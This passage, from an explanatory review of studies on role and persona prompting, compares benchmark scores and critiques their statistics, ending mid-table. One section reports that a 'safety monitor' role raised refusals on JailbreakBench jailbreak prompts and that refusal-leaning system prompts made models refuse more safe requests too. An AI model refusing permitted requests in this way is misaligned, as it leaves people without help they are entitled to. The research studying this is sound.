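| BioProBench (protocol questions) | 76.0 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| BioProBench (finding errors) | 70.2 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 68.9 |
| BioProBench (ordering steps) | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Average | 72.7 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 72.1 |

The matched profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline on average, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. It also did slightly worse than the profile from the wrong profession. The one-sentence role, which is closest to what people usually type, scored above the baseline on four tests and below it on five. Kassis compared the matched profile with each of the four other prompts on each of the nine tests, and none of the 36 differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

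These results are less likely than those of Khan and colleagues to be due to errors in answer extraction. Every question included an instruction to end the reply with a line in a fixed format, and nearly all replies ended that way.

They also help show whether roles benefit a model that already reasons before answering. On the 280 repeated questions, the median amount of reasoning rose from about 600 tokens with the baseline to about 1,300 with the profile, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.8. The profile lengthened the model's working, as the teacher role did with ChatGPT in 2023, but this time the extra working made little difference to accuracy.

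A successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much with the matched profile as with the baseline, partly because the prompt was longer and partly because the model wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as much.

### When a role uses up the budget

The profile did more harm when the model had to carry out a long task. Kassis gave Gemini 60 bioinformatics problems, each with data files and analysis software, and ran every problem three times with the baseline and three times with the bioinformatician profile. The model solved 56.7% of the problems with the baseline and 46.7% with the profile, a difference of −10 points (interval −16.7 to −3.3).

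The individual runs gave differences of −11.7, −18.3 and 0 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The main cause seems to be that more attempts reached the limit of 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes, because the system resent the whole profile at every turn. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts hit a limit, compared with 61 of 180 with the baseline. In the first run, the model solved about 88% of the problems it finished within the limits, with or without the profile.

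That last comparison doesn't prove that the reasoning was equally good, because the two prompts led the model to finish different problems. The virtual machines may also have kept software from earlier attempts, which could have saved time in some runs. Still, the result is better evidence that long profiles waste a limited budget than that they make a model worse at biology.

In the same study, service errors made a role appear to help. On the first pass through SuperGPQA, the provider's service returned an error for 27.9% of the baseline calls but only 1.2% of those with the matched profile. If those errors count as wrong answers, the profile beats the baseline by 17.6 points. The unrelated profile and the general guide did just as well by this measure, so the apparent gain did not come from scientific expertise. Kassis could not identify the mechanism, but retrying the failed calls reduced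 the gain to 0.8 points.

All this comes from one model in one software setup. Kassis also cites Basil and colleagues (2025), who tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions and found no consistent benefit from expert roles.

### What averages and exam questions can miss

An average effect near zero can result from a gain on one kind of task and a loss on another. Hu and colleagues report such a split, with higher scores in some categories of open-ended task and lower accuracy on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues failed to predict the best role for each question, but the effect of roles may still be predictable for a kind of task. For example, someone might know that roles help with drafting reports without knowing which algebra problems they help with.

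The other objection is that people rarely give a model a role to help it pass a multiple-choice exam. They ask it to review a contract as a lawyer, for example, so that it notices what a lawyer would. Zheng and colleagues list the lack of open-ended questions as a limitation, and Kassis says that rule-based scoring cannot judge the design of an experiment or the clarity of an explanation.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested roles on requests of this kind. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and wrote two versions of each, one with the role and one without. They added the same checkable rules to both, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

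A judge model scored the replies against a checklist written from the version without the role. A program checked whether the replies followed the added rules. The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points of its scale.

| Model | Correctness (judged) | Expert depth (judged) | Following rules (checked by program) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +6.1 | +19.8 | −24.5 |
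| Qwen3.5-9B | +6.6 | +18.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +8.0 | +19.6 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +9.1 | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.6 | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.5 | +1.0 | −30.1 |

The gains in depth are a serious challenge to the view that roles do nothing. They are large for six of the eight models, and Ji and colleagues report that they remain after allowing for reply length. The depth score covers skills such as setting priorities and noticing exceptions, which a multiple-choice test would mostly not measure.

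The correctness scores are weaker evidence about accuracy, although they rose for seven of the eight models. The judge had no answer key and didn't look anything up, so a confident reply in professional language could have seemed more correct than it was. In one example, a model writing a heart-failure guideline as a cardiologist gave more expert detail but also invented a reference. Rule-following, the one outcome that didn't depend on a judge's opinion, got worse for every model. This matters to anyone who needs a reply in a particular format, though it isn't a measure of factual accuracy.

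*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a smaller overall effect from 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. Roles did best on questions that called for advice, in fields such as medicine and psychology. In Kassis's nine question-and-answer tests, however, the matched profiles did worst relative to the baseline in medicine, losing 2.2 points on MedXpertQA. Both results can be true, since a medical role may help a model organise its advice without helping it choose the right diagnosis from a list. Judge models' bias towards certain formats could also explain part of the gain on open-ended questions.

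## The view that roles improve manner and caution but cost factual accuracy

Studies that favour expert roles and studies that find no benefit often used different measures. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the general quality of written answers, while Zheng and colleagues counted correct options on an exam. Hu and colleagues argue that the conflicting results depend on the kind of task. They say a role strengthens what a model learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusal, but interferes with its recall of facts from pre-training.

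### Six small models and twelve roles

Their March 2026 study used six open models. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are ordinary assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B are distilled models, meaning that their developer trained them to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

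Eight of the twelve roles were experts matched to the eight categories of MT-Bench, such as a mathematician for the maths questions. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the roles from the ExpertPrompting template, at lengths of roughly 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest maths role was "You are a mathematician". The longest also included instructions to double-check every operation and watch for sign errors, so any effect of length includes the effect of such instructions.

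Hu and colleagues also compared roles in the system prompt with roles in the user's message. Llama gained more and lost less when the role was in the system prompt, but placement made little difference to Qwen or to the mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral. They attribute the difference between models to how thoroughly each developer had trained its model to follow system prompts. The essay rules in *Prompt Design at Scale* also worked best in different places for different models, so developers have to test placement on the model they use.

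### Factual questions

For MMLU, the researchers put five sample questions with answers before each test question and took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, so errors in answer extraction can't explain the results. The main scores, which appear to be Qwen2.5-7B's, were 71.6% at baseline, 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. The drop with the longest roles is about 740 of the 14,042 questions, far more than sampling error would produce.

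The results by subject make it doubtful that expertise caused the drop. None of the twelve roles was an expert in MMLU's social sciences or its mixed group of "other" subjects, so Hu and colleagues used the helpful assistant for both. In their full results, Qwen scored the same with the matched expert as without it in science (68.3%) and the humanities (63.6%). Its score fell only in the two groups that used the helpful assistant, from 82.7% to 78.1% and from 76.4% to 70.7%. The baseline used Qwen's default system prompt, which already includes "You are a helpful assistant", so in these results Qwen lost accuracy only when one helpful assistant prompt replaced another. However, a chart in the same paper shows accuracy falling in all four groups, and Hu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

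With the same helpful-assistant role, Llama's overall score fell from 68.4% to 46.3%, and its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. It still scored 68.0% on the "other" subjects. A role is unlikely to remove a model's knowledge of one group of subjects and leave another largely intact, so the prompt may instead have made Llama favour a particular option letter whatever the question was. Replacing Llama's default system prompt with an empty one, which assigned no role, also lowered its score by 4.4 points.

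The other four models in the full results did lose accuracy with matched expert roles in science and the humanities, by between 0.2 and 19.7 points. So there is good evidence that a role can lower a small model's MMLU score, but much less evidence that it does so by impairing recall. The effect may also be smaller in larger models. When Kassis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash a one-sentence expert role, its average score on nine science tests was only 0.2 points below the baseline.

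### Open-ended answers

On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B graded the answers from 1 to 10. With the longest roles, scores rose by 0.65 for extraction (finding information in a supplied text), 0.60 for science and technology, and 0.40 for reasoning. Writing and role-play scores also rose. Scores fell by 0.10 for maths, 0.20 for humanities and 0.65 for coding.

One task was to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. With the writing role, Qwen added a subject line and listed three points for comment, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. Another task was to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but with the mathematician role it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one, and its grade fell from 9 to 1.5.

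The table shows how the matched role changed each grade for the five models in the full results, which leave out Mixtral. The last row gives the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.25 | −1.35 |
| Role-play | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
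| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 | +1.00 | +0.95 |
| Maths | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 | +0.05 | −0.70 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 | +0.60 | +1.45 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| Science and technology | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 | +0.40 | +0.07 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 | +0.70 | −0.47 |
| MT-Bench average | −0.03 | +0.23 | −1.58 | +0.22 | −0.05 |
| MMLU | −2.7 | −22.1 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −18.2 |

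Qwen's and Llama's grades moved in the same direction in seven of the eight categories, which is some evidence of a real pattern. Mistral doesn't fit the pattern, because its grades fell in every category. Its second-largest fall was in extraction, the category with the largest headline gain. Three of the headline changes match Qwen's column exactly, but that column lists extraction at +0.20, compared with +0.65 in the headline figures, and humanities at −0.85, compared with −0.20.

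The grades are also noisy. With only 20 replies per category, a single reply's grade falling from 9 to 1 lowers the average by 0.4. Qwen's coding grade was 7.40 ± 0.58 without the role and 6.75 ± 1.0 with it. If those margins are standard errors, all eight of Qwen's changes are smaller than twice their combined standard errors.

The way Hu and colleagues sort the tasks is also a problem. They list reasoning without examples among the abilities from pre-training, which the theory predicts roles will damage. They attributed a rise in the reasoning grade to better formatting and a fall in the maths grade to disrupted logic. Either explanation may be right, but the theory would be more convincing if they had sorted the tasks into categories before seeing the results.

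Almost any role improved the distilled models' performance in reasoning, coding and science. Hu and colleagues point out that the models' training on DeepSeek-R1's output was mostly in these subjects, and suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning the models learned from it. Even so, only R1-Llama's average MT-Bench score improved, and both models lost accuracy on MMLU.

### Depth against clarity

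*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, from May 2026, reports a larger test of open-ended answers, with 1,140 questions and separate grades for six kinds of quality. GPT-4o mini answered every question under four conditions:

- **Baseline:** a neutral instruction with no role.
- **General expert:** a short role such as "You are an expert economist".
- **Embedding:** the closest match among 38 expert roles. Software turned the question and the roles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared them.
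- **Hybrid:** a role that Gemini Flash picked from a shortlist of the closest matches.

Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without information about which condition had produced them. The "Timeliness" grade in the table measures whether time-sensitive information was correct.

| Quality | Baseline | General expert | Embedding | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 3.986 | 4.005 |
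| Depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.896 | 3.923 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.725 | 4.780 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.780 | 4.809 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.514 | 4.550 |
| Timeliness | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.922 | 3.911 |
| Average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.349 | 4.382 |

The averages are almost identical because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The hybrid method raised depth by 0.29 but lowered clarity by 0.35. This complicates the claim that roles improve manner, since an answer can sound more expert and be harder to read. Accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07 with the two methods that chose from the 38 roles, and hardly changed with the general expert. Hu and colleagues would expect a drop, but the differences are tiny and the judge had no answer key.

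The type of question mattered more than the averages show. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, the hybrid method scored 4.403 and the baseline 4.376. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates lowers inflation, the baseline scored 4.435 and the hybrid method 4.319, so someone who wants a plain explanation is probably better off without a role. The hybrid method also scored highest in medicine and psychology, while the baseline scored highest in finance, law, science and technology.

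Roles made the answers longer, and judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five judge models favoured longer answers, while a Claude model tended to favour shorter ones. A similar preference in Claude Haiku might explain part of the loss of clarity. Hu and colleagues found the opposite bias when Mistral graded its own answers one at a time. Mistral preferred the maths role's answers in 68 of 100 cases, although Qwen3-32B's grades for maths fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that role. Hu and colleagues therefore had models compare answers side by side when building their own system, but the MT-Bench grades still came from rating each answer alone.

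Ji and colleagues examined a more specific risk to accuracy in long answers: unsupported details such as statistics, citations and names. Six of their eight models did slightly worse on this measure with a role, by up to 2.5 points, and two did slightly better. The decline disappeared when they adjusted for length, so the roles probably led to more unsupported details by making the models write more. They also had Gemini, GPT and Claude models re-score 200 pairs of answers. The gains in depth remained, but whether a role raised or lowered correctness depended on which model was judging, so these open-ended tests don't support a firm conclusion about accuracy.

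### The "safety monitor" and the threshold for refusing

The safety monitor role produced the largest of the main gains reported by Hu and colleagues. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get round refusals, the longest version of the role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The five-token version, "You are a safety monitor", raised it by 8.9 percentage points. The test had 79 prompts, so these gains amount to 14 and 7 extra refusals.

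The 53.2% baseline matches Qwen's refusal rate with an empty system prompt. With its default prompt, Qwen refused 55.7% of requests, so the gain over normal use is a little smaller. Gains on the two larger sets of harmful requests were also smaller, at 4.8 and 2.4 points in the full results. Llama's refusals rose on all three tests, but Mistral's rate on JailbreakBench stayed at 68.4%.

The distilled models refused almost nothing, whatever role they were given. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation had erased their safety training. But the researchers cut replies off at 256 tokens, and a reasoning model can easily use that many on its reasoning, so some replies may have ended before the model could refuse.

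All three tests contained only harmful requests. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the results can't show whether the role helped the models recognise harm or just made them refuse more. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects in 13 models. Their system prompts gave priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or answering directly, instead of roles. They calculated two quantities from the share of harmful requests that a model refused (H) and the share of safe requests that it refused (F):

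d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here, z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model has a stronger tendency to refuse both kinds.

All 13 models were more inclined to refuse when the prompt favoured refusing. The average c, which is lower when a model is more inclined to refuse, was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing. Changes in d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones, were smaller and less consistent. With d′ fixed at 2.4, close to its average, that change in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of safe requests from 4% to 7%. The evidence comes mainly from ten open models, because the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered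 only 28 to 30 requests each.

The safety monitor may work in a similar way. Its longer versions told the model to avoid unnecessary refusals, which might make it refuse fewer safe requests, but Hu and colleagues did not test that. A later section covers prompts that use a fictional frame to get past refusals.

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar shift in medicine. Five medical models decided whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases. The medical roles also made models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 points. That choice is more often right for a suspected stroke than for a routine complaint, so the roles could have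 changed the results without changing the models' medical knowledge. The distinction between recall and manner doesn't explain why accuracy rose on one group of cases and fell on the other, because the task was the same for both.

### Does following instructions interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts a model into an instruction-following mode that makes it worse at recalling facts. Their best evidence is that longer roles lowered MMLU scores more, but also produced larger gains on safety and in several MT-Bench categories. They also report that models more heavily trained to follow system prompts showed both larger losses and larger gains.

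This mechanism is a conjecture, and the experiments don't isolate it. A longer role contains more words, more instructions and more detail about the subject, any of which could change the scores. The researchers didn't measure how well a model followed instructions and recalled facts under the same role, and they didn't look for the two modes in its internal activity.

Ji and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the idea, since all eight models they tested followed explicit rules less well when given a role. Compliance fell more for rules about a reply's content than for rules about its format. A role might still strengthen some kinds of instruction-following, such as adopting a tone, while weakening others.

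Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found better evidence that learning to follow instructions can reduce recall. They asked models for the areas of 100 places and counted answers within 5% as correct. The version of Gemma-3-27B that had only been pre-trained got 88% right. The version trained to follow instructions got 59% in its normal chat format and 58% when it only had to complete a sentence such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is". For two other models, the gap between versions was only 8 points.

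Khalil and Mourad conclude that the loss lies in the model's parameters, not in the prompt. Removing the chat instructions did not improve recall, which suggests they were not temporarily suppressing it. A role prompt does not change the parameters, so this result does not show that a role could cause a similar loss. But Khalil and Mourad did not test roles, and a role could affect recall in some other way.

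Text other than a role can also affect how a model uses its knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes tests in which a prompt contradicted a fact the model had memorised. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose could substantially change how much the model relied on its memory. A role might lower factual accuracy in the same way, just by adding text to the prompt.

### Using a role only where it helps

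Hu and colleagues used their findings to build PRISM, a system that chooses for each query whether to answer in the style of an expert role. The model writes practice questions for each role and answers them with and without the role. It compares each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and counts the role as helpful only if the answer given with the role wins both times. The researchers use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that reproduces the role's style without the role prompt. They also train a gate, a small classifier that turns the adapter on or off for each new query.

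PRISM raised Qwen's combined score on all the tests from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 for matched role prompts. Its MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, largely because the gate turned on the adapter for only about 6% of those questions. The gate turned it on for 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. Across 15 categories, the gate tended to turn on the adapter more often where role prompts had helped more (a correlation of 0.65). This is reasonable evidence that a system can identify kinds of task that suit a role, even though Zheng and colleagues couldn't predict the best role for individual exam questions.

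The improvement in answer quality is less certain, since Qwen's MT-Bench average rose by only 0.20. PRISM also lost some of the role's effect on safety: 62.0% of the JailbreakBench prompts were refused with PRISM, compared with 69.6% with the role prompt. The gate left the adapter off for 97.6% of queries to R1-Llama and 99.4% of queries to R1-Qwen, although Hu and colleagues had found that almost any role improved these models' answers on reasoning, coding and science.

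## Does the meaning of the role matter, or only the added words?

Almost any role improved the reasoning, coding and science answers of the distilled models that Hu and colleagues tested. Kassis's expert profiles did slightly worse than profiles from the wrong profession. A role may therefore work by adding text to the prompt, whatever the text means. If meaning does matter, a matched expert should beat a mismatched one, and giving a model a favourite colour should not change its maths score. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested both predictions on nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

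### Three measures of a role's effect

The study covered 27 tasks with 21,575 questions from TruthfulQA, GSM8K, the MATH competition problems, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and BIG-Bench (a large collection that includes logic puzzles). The models answered with no role and with more than thirty one-line roles.

Expertise advantage is the basic comparison with the baseline:

Advantage(role, task) = score with the role − score with no role

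Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that giving a model the role of an expert in the task's subject should never make it perform worse. They don't require the role to improve performance, because a good model should already do its best without one.

Robustness applies the same subtraction to details that have nothing to do with the task, and keeps the worst result:

Robustness(task) = the lowest Advantage among the irrelevant roles

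The irrelevant roles were twelve names and, as a separate group, six favourite colours. A model that ignores such details would score zero.

Fidelity measures whether roles rank in the order that their descriptions suggest, such as a graduate above someone with only primary schooling. It is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation:

Fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

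Fidelity ranges from −1 for a complete reversal of the expected order to 1 for a perfect match. Three roles form three pairs, so if two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, fidelity is 1/3. The researchers calculated fidelity for level of education, how closely an expert's field matched the task, and how specialised the expert was.

### Experts, names and colours

Some expert roles, such as "You are an expert in biology", stayed the same for a whole task, while others were tailored to each question. Gemma-2-27B wrote the tailored roles at three levels of specificity, for example an expert in history (broad), in ancient history (focused) and in Minoan civilization (niche).

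The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. In most of those tasks, it made no significant difference. The tailored roles never significantly lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score, but even focused experts improved it in only 37% of tasks. Niche experts lowered Gemma-2-27B's score in 22% of tasks, twice the share in which they improved it.

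Names and colours had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, although they should have had none. The largest drop with a name was 29.7 points, on questions where a supplied passage contradicts what the model has learned. The largest drop with a colour was 29.1 points, on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them.

On that second task, the matched expert role, "You are an expert in tracking shuffled objects", was even more harmful, lowering two models' scores by about 34 points. Two possible explanations don't depend on what the line means. The line may have lowered scores by making the models answer at once, since Kong and colleagues had found that ChatGPT did much better on a task of this kind when a role led it to write out its working. The program that searched the responses for answers may also have missed some.

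In 3% to 14% of tasks, even the worst name or colour scored higher than no role. In one case, the worst of the twelve names scored 20.1 points higher. A name gives no information about the questions, so the prompt without a role must have worked unusually badly for that model.

### How low the worst of twelve falls by chance

The robustness score is biased downward, because the lowest of twelve differences from the baseline will usually be below zero even if the names have no average effect on accuracy. Suppose a task has 800 questions and each name changes whether the model is right on 10% of them, with gains and losses equally likely. Each difference from the baseline then has a standard deviation of √(0.10/800), or 1.1 points. The lowest of twelve independent draws falls about 1.6 standard deviations below the average, so the expected robustness score is about −1.8 points. For the logic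 puzzles, which had only 200 questions, it would be about −3.6 points.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted an effect only if a binomial test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. That helps, but a test at this level is meant for one comparison, and they describe no correction for picking the worst of several roles. If each harmless name has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful, the chance that at least one of twelve does is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%. For six colours it is 14%. Both figures are rough because they assume independent results. The lowest rate in the study, 14% of tasks for Qwen2.5-3B with colours, is therefore about what chance would produce. The highest rate, 59%, and drops of nearly 30 points are well beyond what chance would produce.

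The study's regression is a better safeguard because it estimates the average effect of all the names and all the colours instead of the effect of the worst one. In the regression, the names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly.

### What the content of a role adds

The same regression gives some evidence that the role's meaning matters. Focused and niche experts raised accuracy significantly on average, while broad experts and the fixed "expert in biology" type did not differ significantly from no role. A name and a job title add about the same amount of text in the same place, so length alone can't explain why the name lowered scores and the job title didn't.

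The clearest case is TruthfulQA, where the role of an expert in fact-checking raised the scores of eight of the nine models by 2.3 to 5.3 points. In all nine, it also did better than the roles of experts in unrelated subjects such as chess and marine biology. But a model could also infer from "fact-checking" that the questions contain popular falsehoods, which would help on this test even if the role gave it no expertise.

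Across all tasks, the effects of meaning were small:

| What the role specifies | Levels | Gain per level (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | Six, from uneducated to graduate | 0.7 |
| Match with the task's field | Three, from unrelated to exact | 0.2 |
| Specialisation | Three, from broad to niche | 0.8 |

The two steps from an unrelated expert to an exact match add 0.4 points in total, the same figure Zheng and colleagues found for matching a role to its subject. For education, five steps add 3.5 points, though the graduate role did not fit the pattern. These are differences between roles, not gains over the baseline. Much of the education effect could come from models giving worse answers when told they are uneducated.

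The gain from specialisation may come from hints in the role descriptions. To write a niche role, Gemma had to read the question and identify what was needed to answer it, so the role could be close to advice. In one example that the researchers gave Gemma, a question about a singer came with a passage that contradicted the known facts. The niche expert specialised in applying information from passages about musical authorship "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is the instruction needed to pass the task. Xu and colleagues' physicist had the same problem, because its description outlined the structure of the atom. Such roles work through their meaning, but a plain hint without a role might work as well.

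### Remedies for irrelevant details

Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones to names and colours in the role, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. The first added explicit rules, including one that details irrelevant to the task should not affect the answer. In the second, the model answered without a role and then revised its answer in the role. The third combined the two.

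These remedies worked only for the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, where they reduced the harm from names and colours and kept the benefit of expert roles. In the smaller models, they made expert roles less useful and did not improve robustness overall. Revision could be especially harmful. Two models scored 39 and 43 points below their baselines on pre-algebra when they revised their answers as an expert in that subject.

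Revision also made the roles follow the expected ranking less reliably, probably because the model stayed close to its first answer. For most users, leaving out the irrelevant details is simpler. A business that wants its assistant to have a name can't do that, so it would need to test the name on its own tasks.

### Thirty versions of a helpful assistant

A name differs from an expert title in both wording and meaning. To separate the two, Luz de Araujo and Roth compared 162 roles with their thirty versions of "helpful assistant". Their roles included religions, nationalities, political views and named politicians as well as jobs, and were not the same 162 that Zheng and colleagues used. If only wording mattered, scores should have varied about as much across the roles as across the assistant versions.

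In all seven models, scores varied more across roles than across paraphrases, which mostly stayed close to the score with no role. The widest gap between roles was on TruthfulQA, where GPT-3.5 scored 38.6 points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over three tests, the gap between GPT-3.5's best and worst roles was 20.8 points. GPT-4 had the smallest average gap, at 4.6 points.

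The comparison is slightly unfair because a larger group will usually contain more extreme scores. If scores are normally distributed, the range of 162 draws is about 30% wider than the range of 30 draws. This difference is too small to explain gaps like GPT-3.5's. Refusals could explain part of those gaps, since the models declined an average of 10.5% of prompts when playing the fascist.

Some roles also ranked similarly across models, which suggests that meaning mattered. On MMLU, the average score rose with the role's level of education. On TruthfulQA, the atheist role was among the ten best for every model.

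Expert roles did better as the questions got closer to their field. The table shows their average rank among 193 prompts (the 162 roles, the 30 paraphrases and one prompt with no role), where 1 is best.

| Expert roles | All of MMLU | Wider field | Own subject | No role, same subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law (2 roles) | 75 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| Technology (3 roles) | 60.3 | 26.3 | 22.7 | 22 |
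| Psychologist (1 role) | 56 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Health (11 roles) | 90.6 | 73.1 | 58.6 | 1 |

A lawyer role suits law questions much better than questions in general, which is hard to explain by the added words alone. But of the roles that could be chosen in advance, only the psychologist did better than no role. The best law and technology roles also did better, but Luz de Araujo and Roth could identify them only after seeing the scores.

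The meaning of a role has an effect, but near-synonyms could still produce very different behaviour. Gemma-7B refused 28.7% of prompts in the role of a "black person" and 3.0% in the role of an "african-american person". On questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 refused three times as often in the role of a "homosexual person" as in the role of a "gay person".

### Sixty system messages and a Star Trek prompt

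An early search for the best wording shows how easily a prompt can score best by chance. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) built 60 system messages by combining five openings, three task descriptions and four endings. The openings included "You are an expert mathematician" and "You are as smart as ChatGPT", and one ending was "This will be fun!" Each set of options included a blank, so one of the 60 messages was empty. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B with these messages on up to 100 questions from GSM8K.

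When the models wrote out their working, the results on 100 questions were:

| Model | No system message (%) | Average of the 60 (%) | Lowest and highest (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 40.3 | 35 and 44 |
| Llama2-13B | 47 | 45.4 | 41 and 49 |
| Llama2-70B | 63 | 66.2 | 62 and 70 |

It would be natural to pick the message that scored 70% and expect about 70% from it in future. How far such a score could be off depends on the number of questions:

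standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. At 66% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 100), or 4.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 57% to 75%. At 70% on the 2,410 questions that Zheng and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.9 points.

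All 60 messages were tested on the same questions, so an easy set would raise every score together. Differences between messages are therefore less noisy than the scores themselves, and Llama2-70B's 60 scores had a standard deviation of just 1.8 points. But picking the highest score raises the same problem as picking the worst of twelve, except that here it makes the message look better than it is. The best of 60 draws from a normal distribution is expected to be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. For Llama2-70B that is 70.3%, and the best message scored 70%. The same calculation gives 44.5% for Mistral and 49.2% for Llama2-13B, almost exactly what their best messages scored, so the best message didn't stand out from the rest in any of the models.

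When Battle and Gollapudi retested Llama2-70B's best message on another 100 questions, its score fell from 70% to 39%. That drop is much too large to be due only to luck in the first score. The two sets of questions probably differed in difficulty, or something in the set-up changed.

Battle and Gollapudi also used software that had each model write and improve its own prompts. The highest-scoring result came from Llama2-70B. Its system message addressed the model as if it were on the bridge of a starship and told it to plot a course through turbulence to the source of an anomaly. The answer had to begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate". They concluded that, surprisingly, an apparent fondness for Star Trek could improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

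Their own retest doesn't support this. The Star Trek prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions the software had used to find it, but only 52% on 50 others. On those other 50, Llama2-70B scored 60% with no system message and 56% with the worst of the 60 handwritten messages. The standard error with so few questions is about 7 points, so the Star Trek prompt may not be worse than no system message, but these results don't show that it is better.

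### Polite and rude wording

Tone is another test of added words, since phrases like "would you be so kind" and "hey gofer" give no information about the answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o the same 50 questions in five tones and found that accuracy rose steadily with rudeness. They ran every version ten times, and the four-point difference between the politest and rudest tones was highly significant. But every run used the same 50 questions, so the test shows only that the difference recurs on those questions. Four points is two questions out of 50, and the standard error from using so few questions is about 5 points.

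The pattern disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the test in February 2026 with the same model and questions.

| Tone | 2025 study (%) | February 2026 rerun (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

The 2026 paper also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, adding a sycophantic tone and a threatening one. In July, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used the same models, tones and number of questions, but kept the openings similar in length and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows each model's worst and best tone.

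| Model | May 2026 paper (%) | July 2026 paper (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
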